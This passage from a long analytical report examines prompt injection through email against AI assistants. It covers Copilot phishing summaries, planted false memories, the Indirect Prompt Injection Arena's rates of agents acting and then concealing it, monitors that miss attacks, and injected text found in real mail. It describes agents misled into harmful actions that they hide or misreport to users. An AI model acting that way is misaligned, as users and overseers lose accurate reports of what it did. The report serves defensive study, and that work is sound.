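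Gibney decided what to count before starting and summarised each email ten times.

| Detail in the summary | Clean email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| False invoice amount of €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Real contact's name | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real deadline | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. None of the ten summaries mentioned the hidden notice or mixed the false details with the real ones. Such a mix might have made a reader suspicious.

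The ten runs are weaker evidence than they appear. Gibney had set the model to vary its output as little as possible, so each run nearly repeated the same test. The experiment used only one hostile message, the model had almost no instructions beyond a request to summarise, and the add-in had no defences. Gibney also did not test whether the same instruction would work in visible text. The experiment shows that a basic summariser can fail in this way, but not how often commercial ones do.

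Dana could discover this deception by opening the email, which shows the real amount. But if the assistant had forwarded her contracts, she couldn't discover that by reading the stranger's message, because the instructions in it are hidden.

### Phishing through Copilot's summaries

An attacker may want the user to see the injected text without knowing who wrote it. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes emails that made Microsoft's Copilot add a security alert to an otherwise normal summary. The alert reported a login from an unknown device and offered a link to secure the account. Because it appeared in Copilot's summary rather than in an email under a stranger's name, it looked like a notice from Microsoft.

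Permiso, a security company, tested three places where users can ask Copilot to summarise a message:

- The "Summarize" button in Outlook refused when the injected text was obvious. With longer and more natural emails, it sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included parts of the injected text.
- The Copilot chat pane in Outlook was usually more cautious, but it followed hidden instructions in some mail programs.
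- Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, was the most likely to add the attacker's text to its summary.

Dana could therefore get a warning in one window and a phishing link in another for the same email, even though she thinks she is using the same assistant in both. Permiso gives no counts, so the size of these differences is unknown.

In some tests, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put their content into the link. A user who clicked the link to "secure" their account would have sent those messages to the attacker. Permiso notes that the result would depend on what Copilot could access and the employer's other protections.

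Permiso reported the problem on January 23, 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within a week, finished its fixes on March 11, and published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133 a day later. Underhill (2026), in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, reports that the findings do not indicate widespread use by criminals.

Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, told Underhill that people's distrust of suspicious emails does not carry over to AI summaries. This is plausible, since a summary removes many of the signs people have learned to check, such as the sender's address and clumsy wording. But Permiso's tests of Copilot did not measure whether people would click more often.

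### Memories planted by email

If a hostile email can change what an assistant remembers, the harm may come weeks after the user has read a normal summary. For example, an email could plant the false memory that Dana's company has approved an outside address for contract reviews. When she later asks the assistant to send a contract for review, it would use that address and might explain that it was following her preference. By then the email would no longer be in the assistant's context, and it might be gone from her mailbox too.

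Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested this kind of attack on personal agents that keep memories and read mail. Each test case had four parts:

- an inbox with several harmless emails and one hostile one;
- a false fact or preference for the agent to store;
- a later question, asked in a new conversation;
- a description of what would count as a safe or a manipulated answer.

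The researchers wrote 200 cases, each with a false memory, and put each memory directly into an agent using GPT-5.4. They kept the 108 cases in which the memory changed the agent's later answers. They used 52 of these to train a small model to write hostile emails, rewarding it when an email succeeded against an imitation agent, and kept the other 56 for the test. They tried each test email once and gave the attacker no feedback.

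An attack succeeded completely only if the agent stored the false memory, did not reveal this to the user, and later gave an answer that reflected it. Some runs began when a user asked the agent to check and summarise the mail. Others began on a schedule, such as an hourly check for urgent mail.

| Agent | Start of the run | Memory stored | Nothing revealed | Later answer affected | Complete success |
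|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Schedule | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | User's request | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Schedule | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | User's request | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | User's request | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% |

The researchers tried five hand-written attacks for comparison, and none succeeded completely against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The result therefore depends on emails tailored to the purpose, although the attacker could produce them without access to the victim's agent.

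Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have either missed the attack and said nothing or noticed it and told the user. It did not store the memory in 15 of the 56 scheduled runs, and the published percentages imply that it revealed something about the attempt in at least 14 of those 15.

MiniMax-M2.5 stored almost every false memory, but it usually revealed the attack by writing parts of its reasoning into the visible answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that this worked as a crude defence. Models that keep their intermediate steps out of the answer are more pleasant to use but give the user fewer chances to notice an attack.

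The percentages rely on language models' judgments of whether each attack succeeded. The researchers also kept only false memories that worked on GPT-5.4, which raises the share of GPT-5.4's later answers that were affected. The tests began with the hostile email already in the inbox, so they did not include spam filters. They also did not follow the memories over weeks of use.

AgentDoG, a monitor that examines the whole record of each run and compares the agent's steps with the user's task, missed 93.46% of the attacks on OpenClaw, the system that ran GPT-5.4, and 40.38% of those on the Claude agent. These agents routinely save notes, so saving one looks normal unless the monitor recognises that the note is false.

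### Asking the assistant what it did

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a cautious user also asks the agent to report what it checked and did. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the share of attacks that fully succeeded fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, or one case in 56. The drop was smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 48.2% to 23.2%, and with the older Sonnet 4.5, from 71.4% to 19.6%.

For Sonnet 4.6, these percentages correspond to 19 stored memories and 13 complete successes. In at least 13 of the 19 cases, the agent stored a false memory and did not disclose it, even though the user had asked what it did. If Dana asked the same question and the list of actions she got left out the one that mattered, she would probably trust the summary more than if she had not asked.

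This is the closest evidence that an email can make an assistant deny an action. The published figures do not separate incomplete lists from statements that the agent saved nothing. The question was also part of the original request, whereas Dana would be more likely to ask after the assistant had written a misleading summary, and it might answer consistently with that summary. The Shortwave test included instructions for a follow-up question, but they concerned whether an email was genuine, not what the assistant had done.

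### What the interface leaves out

The program around the model can hide an action even when the model doesn't try to. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenClaw keeps tool calls out of the conversation by default, and its developers treat it as a fault when they appear there. Users can turn on a view of tool activity, but the option is meant for developers, and few others are likely to know about it. Other programs collapse the record of activity into one line that the user can open. If Dana's program showed only that the assistant had "worked in your mailbox", the line would be the same whether the assistant had only read twelve messages or had also sent three contracts.

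After a scheduled run, the user may receive no message. In OpenClaw, an agent that finds nothing urgent replies with a set phrase, and the software discards the reply to avoid disturbing the user. By default, it also discards up to 300 characters of other text in the same reply. An agent could therefore report that it had saved a note or sent an email, add the set phrase, and the software would discard the report. Zhang and colleagues did not count such cases as hidden, so their figures do not depend on this feature.

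Even an open trace can be hard to read. A tool call contains the tool's name and its parameters, the details the tool works with, such as a recipient or a web address. An interface that shortens long parameters may show the start of an address and cut off the stolen text at the end. One attack on Shortwave put an email's contents into a link in this way, behind an ordinary discount offer. Shortwave's new warning shows the full address. Dana might not recognise her own mail in a long string of encoded characters, but the length could make her hesitate.

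Leaks through images can be even harder to notice. The images load without a click, as Reddy and Gujral describe in the case of EchoLeak, and the one used in the attack on Superhuman Go was a single pixel. Heinzelmann and Port found that neither Shortwave nor Google's mail assistant displayed images in the model's answers, which prevented this kind of leak.

A display fault can also hide text from the user but not from the model. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes an attack on ChatGPT, which used a separate model with no access to the user's memories to read web pages. A hostile page made that model include new instructions in its reply, and ChatGPT followed them when it reread the conversation. A fault in how the ChatGPT website displayed code blocks hid the instructions from the user unless they copied the answer and pasted it somewhere else.

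An attacker can hide instructions without relying on a software fault if the screen shows less than the assistant reads. In 2025, researchers at the security company SafeBreach attacked Gemini through calendar invitations. The calendar listed only five events and put the rest behind a "Show more" button, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*. Gemini read all of them, including a hostile sixth invitation that the user would have seen only by clicking the button.

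## How often assistants act and conceal it in tests

Most of the misleading summaries described so far come from researchers who chose one product and revised their attack until it worked. These cases show that such attacks can succeed, but not how often. Measuring that requires making many attempts on many models and checking the assistant's final answer as well as its actions. In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published the largest test of this kind, a public competition called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The LLMail-Inject contest had drawn more submissions, but it scored only whether the assistant sent the email the attacker wanted, not what it told the user afterwards.

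### The competition

The security company Gray Swan ran the Arena for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. Anthropic proposed it, and other developers helped design it, along with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

Of the 41 scenarios, 18 had agents that used tools for tasks such as handling mail, shopping or controlling home devices, 15 had programming agents, and 8 had agents that operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began with an unfinished conversation between a user and an agent. The participant wrote the hostile text for one place in it, such as the body of an email. The model then took a single turn, in which it could make several tool calls before it answered. The final results exclude four of the scenarios,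 which belonged to a trial round.

Participants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which about one in eight succeeded. The published success rates divide the successes by all attempts, including unsubmitted ones. Participants had little reason to submit an attempt in which the agent took the harmful action but disclosed it, so the competition may have missed some of these cases.

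### A deadline marked as read

In one scenario, a fake marketing message in the inbox makes the assistant mark a deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary.

The organisers chose harmful actions close to the agent's task. Marking mail as read is routine work for a mail assistant, so the tool call doesn't stand out. If this happened to Dana, she would still have the deadline email, but it would look like one she had already dealt with. Her Sent and Trash folders would contain nothing unusual.

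Two judges decided whether an attack had succeeded. The tool judge was a program that compared the agent's actions with the target, in this case a call that marked a particular email as read. The prompt judge was a language model that scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria written for the scenario. One criterion was concealment, and another could be that the agent misled the user about what it had done. The attack passed if every score cleared a threshold of 7, which the organisers based on earlier competitions and did not tune on the new data. The prompt judge did not receive the injected text, so the text could not also manipulate the judge.

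The tool judge was necessary because an agent that ignores an attack also gives an innocent answer. In one attempt, a user asked an agent to buy a packet of coffee, and text on the product page told it to buy three. The agent bought one. Its answer contained nothing suspicious, so it passed the prompt judge, but the tool judge correctly ruled that the attack had failed.

### Acting, then passing the report criteria

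Participants successfully attacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues report that Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed both judges in about 53% of those.

Their label for the second figure, the "tool & prompt judge pass rate", could suggest a share of all attempts. That is impossible, because 53% of attempts cannot have passed both judges if only 16% passed one of them. The 53% must be a share of the attempts in which the agent had already acted:

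P(success) = P(action) × P(report passes | action)

For Gemini this gives 0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085, which matches the published 8.5%. The formula is not exact for the competition as a whole, because nine scenarios used only one judge.

The table's action rates for the three Claude models are estimates from the same formula, calculated by dividing the full success rate by the share of reports that passed. They agree with the 1% to 3% range that the researchers give for the more robust models.

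| Model | Took the harmful action | Report then passed | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 16% | about 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3.1% | 41.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.7% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2.1% | 23.7% | 0.5% |

Attacks on Gemini succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Opus. Gemini took the harmful action about 7.6 times as often, and when it did, it concealed the action from the user about 2.2 times as often. The difference in success therefore comes mostly from how often each model took the action.

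Models that resist injections better are not always more open about the ones they obey. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more robust overall than the older Nova 1 Premier, but 37.8% of its reports after a harmful action met the report criteria, compared with 33.2% for the older model. Among the more robust models, this share ranged from 24% to 46%, with no consistent pattern across companies. The researchers conclude that obeying an injection and meeting the report criteria are at least partly separate tendencies.

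If Dana's assistant used Opus 4.5 and received 1,000 attacks like those in the Arena, it would take the harmful action about 21 times, and about five of these would count as full successes. She could not rely on a warning in the other 16 cases, because some scenarios required the agent to give a false reason for its action. In those scenarios, an attack did not count as a full success if the agent acted and said nothing, even though the user would have learned nothing. The figure for Opus is also based on only about 250 harmful actions.

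### Differences between scenarios and models

Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for agents that operated a screen and 2.51% for programming agents. Agents with tools are the closest match to Dana's case, but their rate may be too high. The programming scenarios used transcripts of real sessions, while the other scenarios used a language model or a prepared answer to simulate the tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the real transcripts looked more like the material used in the models' safety training.

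More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on a difficult science test was weak (−0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance. A model's developer mattered more than its capability, although within the Claude family the more capable models were safer. This agrees with CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which recommends comparing models directly.

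After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus. A stranger who doesn't know which model Dana's assistant uses would therefore do best to develop the email against the strongest model.

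Some attacks also worked across tasks with little rewriting. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks presented the conversation as a simulation and the injected text as its controls.

### Instructions to keep quiet

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, and the average attempt used four of them. Two of the 27 strategies concern what the agent reports to the user. In one, the attacker tells the agent to act silently, and in the other, the attacker supplies the reply it should give.

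| Strategy | Attempts that used it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to act silently | 119,485 | 3.0% |
| Supplying the agent's reply | 28,764 | 3.9% |
| All attempts | 271,588 | 3.2% |

Participants told the agent to keep quiet in 44% of attempts, but those attempts succeeded slightly less often than average. This may be because an order to keep something from the user is a sign of an attack, while a supplied reply can look like a formatting request. The competition did not test this.

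The comparison is also weak evidence about which strategy works better. The strategies overlapped, participants chose them freely, and the 50 most active people produced about 88% of the activity. A skilled participant who liked supplied replies could have raised that strategy's success rate considerably. Even the most successful strategy, imitating the model's own reasoning, had a success rate of only 4.3%.

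### What counted as concealment

In 32 of the 41 scenarios in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), an attack counted as successful only if the agent both performed the harmful action and hid it from the user. Dziemian states this as a general rule, but seven other scenarios used only the tool judge, so an attack could succeed even if the agent told the user everything. The last two used only the prompt judge. The published success rates combine all three kinds of scenario.

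The criteria also covered hiding the action and hiding the source. In one shopping scenario, the user asked for a five-star review, but the attack made the assistant post a one-star review and report that it had posted a five-star one. This hides the action, as the incomplete summary does in the inbox scenario.

To meet a published criterion for a programming scenario, the agent had to run a destructive command that the attacker had planted in a project file and explain it to the user as recommended maintenance. The highest marks went to an agent that enthusiastically described how the command would help. The user would know that the agent had run a cleanup command, but not that the command was destructive or that an attacker had planted it.

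In some of the 8,648 successes, therefore, the agent told its user what it had done but misrepresented the reason. The published totals do not separate these from actions the user never heard about. Dana could question a misleading explanation, but she would have no reason to ask about an action that her summary left out.

### Conditions that affected the rates

The participants knew far more than Dana's stranger would. They could read the whole conversation up to the attack, and they knew the exact tool call they had to cause, including details such as the ID of the deadline email. A real attacker would have to find this out or guess it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on what a single hostile text can achieve. The competition did not include attacks that develop over several messages, which could be more effective.

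The organisers also asked providers to turn off the filters that normally protect their models. Such filters can block many attacks. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a programming agent, an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without additional safeguards and 2.09% with them, according to VentureBeat. Those tests used a later model and a different kind of task, so safeguards may not reduce email attacks by the same amount.

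Most of the models answered without first writing out their reasoning, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, a Chinese open model. The comparison between Gemini and Opus is therefore not quite like for like, although Gemini did worst even with reasoning. When the researchers later replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without it, so reasoning seems to have helped a little.

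### From one attempt to many

A success rate of 0.5% sounds low, but a stranger can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 100, this is 39%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with *p* = 0.085, it is more than 99.9%.

Attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Suppose the other 24 were completely safe and that attempts and successes were spread evenly. Each attempt on one of the 13 would then have a 1.4% chance of success, and 100 attempts on the same scenario would have a 76% chance of at least one success. Averaged over all 37 scenarios, the chance would be 27% instead of 39%.

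Another test of Opus 4.5 shows the same effect with stronger attacks. In a Gray Swan benchmark, a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%. The gap is small at ten attempts and large at 100 because the easy targets are compromised early, leaving those that are harder to attack.

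An attacker who learns from failure could do better than the formula predicts. In the Arena, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

The stranger could also send one email to many people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. That claim is too strong, because an attack that has worked once can fail when repeated on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the successful attacks in the Arena worked again. But an attacker could test an email privately and send only a version that works most of the time, so the thousand results would be far from independent.

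### HackMyClaw, a trial with a real mailbox

A public trial in 2026 had a much more reassuring result. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes HackMyClaw, a website that invited anyone to email an assistant named Fiu and try to make it leak a file of secrets. Fiu ran on OpenClaw and used Claude Opus 4.6. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails. They posed as administrators, invented security emergencies and wrote in several languages, but Fiu never leaked the secrets.

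If the emails had succeeded at the 0.5% rate of attempts on Opus 4.5 in the Arena, about 30 would have worked. The difference is too large to be luck. Fiu used a newer model, which may explain part of the difference, but VentureBeat reported that the same model was much easier to attack when it operated a graphical interface.

The senders also had a harder task than the participants in the Arena. Irarrázaval had instructed Fiu not to reply to emails, because replying to all of them would have cost too much. Fiu could still reply, so part of the challenge was persuading it to. Most senders therefore got no reply that they could use to improve their next attempt. Irarrázaval considers an exchange of 20 messages more dangerous than 20 separate attempts, and would let Fiu answer everyone if cost were not a concern.

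Fiu's standing instructions specifically prohibited it from revealing the secrets file in response to anything in an email. Irarrázaval saw the model refer to these rules in its reasoning. Dana could give her assistant a similar rule about passwords, but she could hardly list every contract it must not send or every message it must not mark as read. The harmful actions in the Arena looked like part of the agent's work, whereas a stranger's request for a file of secrets is suspicious in itself.

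Around the 500th email, Fiu saved a note that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. At first it processed emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval then changed the set-up so that Fiu read each email in a fresh context. Dana's assistant would normally find one hostile message among many honest ones, with no earlier attacks to make it suspicious.

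None of the 6,000 emails succeeded. This is good evidence that a strong model with a clear rule can resist many strangers who get no feedback, but it does not give a failure rate for ordinary mail assistants. If the attempts had been independent and equally promising, the result would give 95% confidence that the true success rate was below about 0.05%. The emails did not meet these conditions, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes and some messages only congratulated Fiu on its publicity.

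The trial also gives no information about concealment, because Fiu never leaked the secrets and other harmful actions were not scored. Google suspended Fiu's account for three days after thousands of incoming emails and rapid automated requests. A stranger who flooded one mailbox with attempts might be noticed in the same way.

Irarrázaval came away less worried about prompt injection, but would still not trust an agent with unlimited permissions.

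### Published results for later models

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The results have generally improved since the Arena. For example, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* shows gains from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. In September 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

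Anthropic's injection tests of Fable 5.1 included a fallback in which the older Opus 4.8 can answer when one of the company's safety filters blocks a request. The results therefore apply to the product as well as the model.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it covered. Anthropic also warned that Opus 5.5 was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

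The success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models depends on the type of attack, according to OpenAI figures updated in August 2026. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the Sol model. Indirect attacks, which include those that arrive by email, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These are averages over OpenAI's own test environments, so they cannot be compared directly with the Arena's rates or treated as the chance of a real theft.

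These figures are less informative about what the user learns. Anthropic counts the attacks in which the model obeys the attacker's text, whatever it then tells the user. TechRepublic describes OpenAI's percentages as rates of successful attack attempts and mentions no criterion for what the model reports to the user. Even CAISI's account of the Arena competition, which it helped analyze, discusses hijacked agents without mentioning concealment.

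Benchmarks derived from the Arena may also score what the assistant tells its user, because Gray Swan released the judging system with the scenarios. A single success rate would still be ambiguous. If one assistant obeys 4% of attacks and always tells its user, and another obeys 2% and never tells its user, the second looks safer in a test that counts only actions. The first looks safer in a test that also requires concealment, where it would score 0% and the second 2%.

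Which assistant is better for Dana depends on what the attack does, so neither ranking would settle the question. If an attack marks a deadline email as read, an honest report lets her undo the damage, so the first assistant is better. If the attack sends her contracts to a stranger, an honest report comes too late to get them back, and an assistant that obeys half as often has an advantage. To choose, she would need to know how often each assistant takes harmful actions and what share of them it conceals.

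In a separate test of a related ability, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks without a monitor detecting them. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The test doesn't measure what a model tells its user after a stranger's email has misled it.

Dziemian announced quarterly updates of the Arena with new scenarios and current models, but by mid-August 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* listed no results from a second round. The Arena's separate figures for acting and for passing the report criteria are therefore still for models from 2025. Anthropic alone has since released Opus 4.6, 4.8, 5 and 5.5.

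## Attacks found in real mail

Criminals have begun to send emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. In the best-documented cases, there is no evidence that a victim's assistant followed the instructions. Most of the reports come from companies that sell email security. These companies see a lot of hostile mail, but they also gain customers when a threat sounds large, so the number of attacks they report is more reliable than their warnings about the danger.

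### Text written for spam filters

Most of the injected text in real mail is meant to mislead the language models that security products use to judge whether a message is hostile, rather than an assistant like Dana's. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an example from September 6, 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice with a hidden instruction to classify the message as benign.

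Often the hidden text contains no instructions. In spring 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the mail-security company Sublime Security examined two phishing emails. One contained hidden text from a genuine Adidas newsletter, and the other a hidden passage from a romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that enough harmless text would get the emails past the filter. Wescott told IT Brew about "a few dozen" unique cases in one week, but had not seen the trick work.

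Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection Sublime had seen in real attacks by June was an attempt to mislead security tools. Bertiger and Wescott put the kind that makes headlines at less than 1%, but do not give the total.

Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls text aimed at security scanners "indirect" injection and text aimed at mail agents "direct" injection. Both are indirect in the usual sense because they arrive in content that the model reads, so Sublime's figures should be interpreted with care.

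A search for injected instructions can also return a very large number of messages that contain none. Microsoft (2026) searched the mail that its Defender product scans for a rare set of invisible characters that researchers had used to hide instructions. The first search also caught messages with the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those messages, most of the remaining hits came from harmless sources, such as security researchers and mail gateways.

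On February 9, 2026, the daily count of flagged messages jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million, and later peaked at 2.37 million. Microsoft examined a sample and found no instructions for an AI. The senders, who were offering business loans, had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise the words. This campaign accounted for about 96% of the flagged messages.

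Microsoft's search covered only one way of hiding text, so it would have missed an instruction written in white letters or as a plainly worded request. The result shows that millions of hits for a suspicious character do not mean millions of attacks on assistants, but it doesn't rule out injected instructions in the mail.

### False summaries and forwarded invoices

Barracuda, another mail-security company, had already reported hidden prompts for assistants in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025). On October 7, 2026, it published details of a phishing campaign that targeted both the human reader and the assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises them. The sample email looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment for the human reader. If that person overlooked the email, the hidden text could make an assistant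 present it as legitimate or urgent.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the assistant to add to its summary a false priority item about a change to a supplier's payment details. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* lists this among the examples Barracuda's researchers observed, along with a CV that instructed screening software to give the candidate a perfect rating.

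In both emails, the attacker wanted the assistant to write a false summary that would mislead a person into doing the damage. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and neither news account mentions an assistant that followed the instructions. A successful attack would be hard to recognise afterwards. If Dana opened the attachment because her summary described it as urgent, her employer would probably record an ordinary phishing incident, since the attachment and the stolen password would look the same whether or not a summary had misled her.

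*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that on October 22, 2026, Sublime saw a fraud campaign with false invoices for about $88,000. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target companies, added invented email threads, and usually wrote to the financial controller. They used invisible text to instruct any mail agent to forward the message and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like the company's own accounts-payable address.

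The instruction was probably meant to get the invoice forwarded from the controller's own mailbox to the people who pay bills, as if the controller had passed it on. It would not have stolen any data. The hidden text, as Trent quotes it, included no instruction to delete the sent copy or leave the forwarding out of a summary, so a controller who looked in Sent would have found the forwarded email.

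Sublime tested the message on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent reports no victim whose agent forwarded the invoice and does not say how many messages there were.

Criminals can commit invoice fraud without exploiting an assistant. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes an August 2026 campaign of more than a million emails that asked for nearly $50,000. These emails also impersonated executives and included invented threads. Criminals who already send such mail can add a hidden instruction with almost no extra effort, so its presence shows that they think it is worth trying, not that it has worked.

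### Injection tools for sale

Criminals can also buy software that writes the hostile messages. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injected instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Proofpoint published these findings in July 2026, according to Underhill's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

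Unlike the messages that Barracuda and Sublime found, the samples from these tools are meant to extract data. One was a PDF that looked like a confidentiality agreement and contained an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many security products, did not flag it. Because of where the instruction sits in the file, Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process it.

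Another sample, a calendar invitation, is the most similar to the message Dana got from a stranger. It contained instructions for the assistant to upload financial data to a place the attacker controlled and then delete the prompt. The invitation appeared in the recipient's calendar without anyone accepting it. Proofpoint mentions no instruction about what the assistant should tell its user.

An advertisement for a tool doesn't prove that the tool works or that anyone buys it. Proofpoint had not yet seen attackers hide text from human readers regularly or at large scale. It suspects most criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

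### Surveys of injected text on web pages

Outsiders can search the public web for hidden instructions, but not other people's mail. In April 2026 Google published a study of Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for typical injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

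Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were attempts to steal data, and these were mostly crude experiments. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so both counts could be small.

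*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) provides the missing counts. A search of about 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 archive found 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had added roughly 81% of the injections. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The most common template merely instructed the model to produce random numbers.

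The researchers tested such text in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing it. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text, but the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept more of the page's structure. This matters for mail because it often reaches an assistant as plain text.

Both surveys relied on known phrases, so they would have missed an instruction that reads like an ordinary business request, as the one in EchoLeak did. Web pages also differ from mail in who writes them and why. A shop might put an instruction on its own site to get an AI to recommend its products, but a thief who wants Dana's contracts has more reason to email her.

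### What the vendors could have seen

Researchers have found dozens of flaws through which an assistant could leak data, so criminals may have found some of them first. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak. It was in a good position to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service, where investigators could have searched for image addresses that contained a second, unfamiliar address.

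Such a search covers only the period for which the company has kept suitable records, and it works best when the attack has a distinctive form. A vendor that finds nothing can say that it has no evidence of exploitation, but not that none took place.

Different companies could look for each kind of leak. In ShadowLeak, the requests came from OpenAI's own servers, so OpenAI could have examined them. In the Superhuman attack, Google received the stolen mail through a form but had no obvious reason to suspect it. Superhuman could have found the leak only if it had kept its assistant's answers.

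A message that an assistant sends with its own mail tool is even harder to detect, because the provider sees a valid email from a signed-in user's account. To recognise a theft, the provider would have to connect that email with the stranger's message that the assistant had read moments earlier.

Employers can seldom make this connection themselves. KnowBe4's *Prompt Injection and the Rise of Agentic Risk* warns that spotting unusual behaviour requires more detailed logs of agents' actions than most organisations keep.

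### What the lack of reports shows

Reports of successful attacks are rare. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed prompt injection victims. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the generative AI project of the security organisation OWASP, later told ReversingLabs that he had seen no evidence of "a routine, large-scale email attack technique yet".

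A theft that the assistant conceals produces few reports, so few reports are weak evidence of safety. They are no evidence of many thefts either, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that *N* thefts have taken place and that each has an independent chance *d* of becoming public. The probability of hearing about none of them is

P(silence | *N* thefts) = (1 − *d*)ᴺ

If there were no thefts, silence would be certain. Hearing nothing therefore multiplies the odds of *N* thefts, versus none, by (1 − *d*)ᴺ. This factor is at most 1, so silence never raises the odds of theft. How far it lowers them depends on *d*.

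The table uses invented figures. It compares 1,000 thefts with none, for someone who at first considers the two equally likely.

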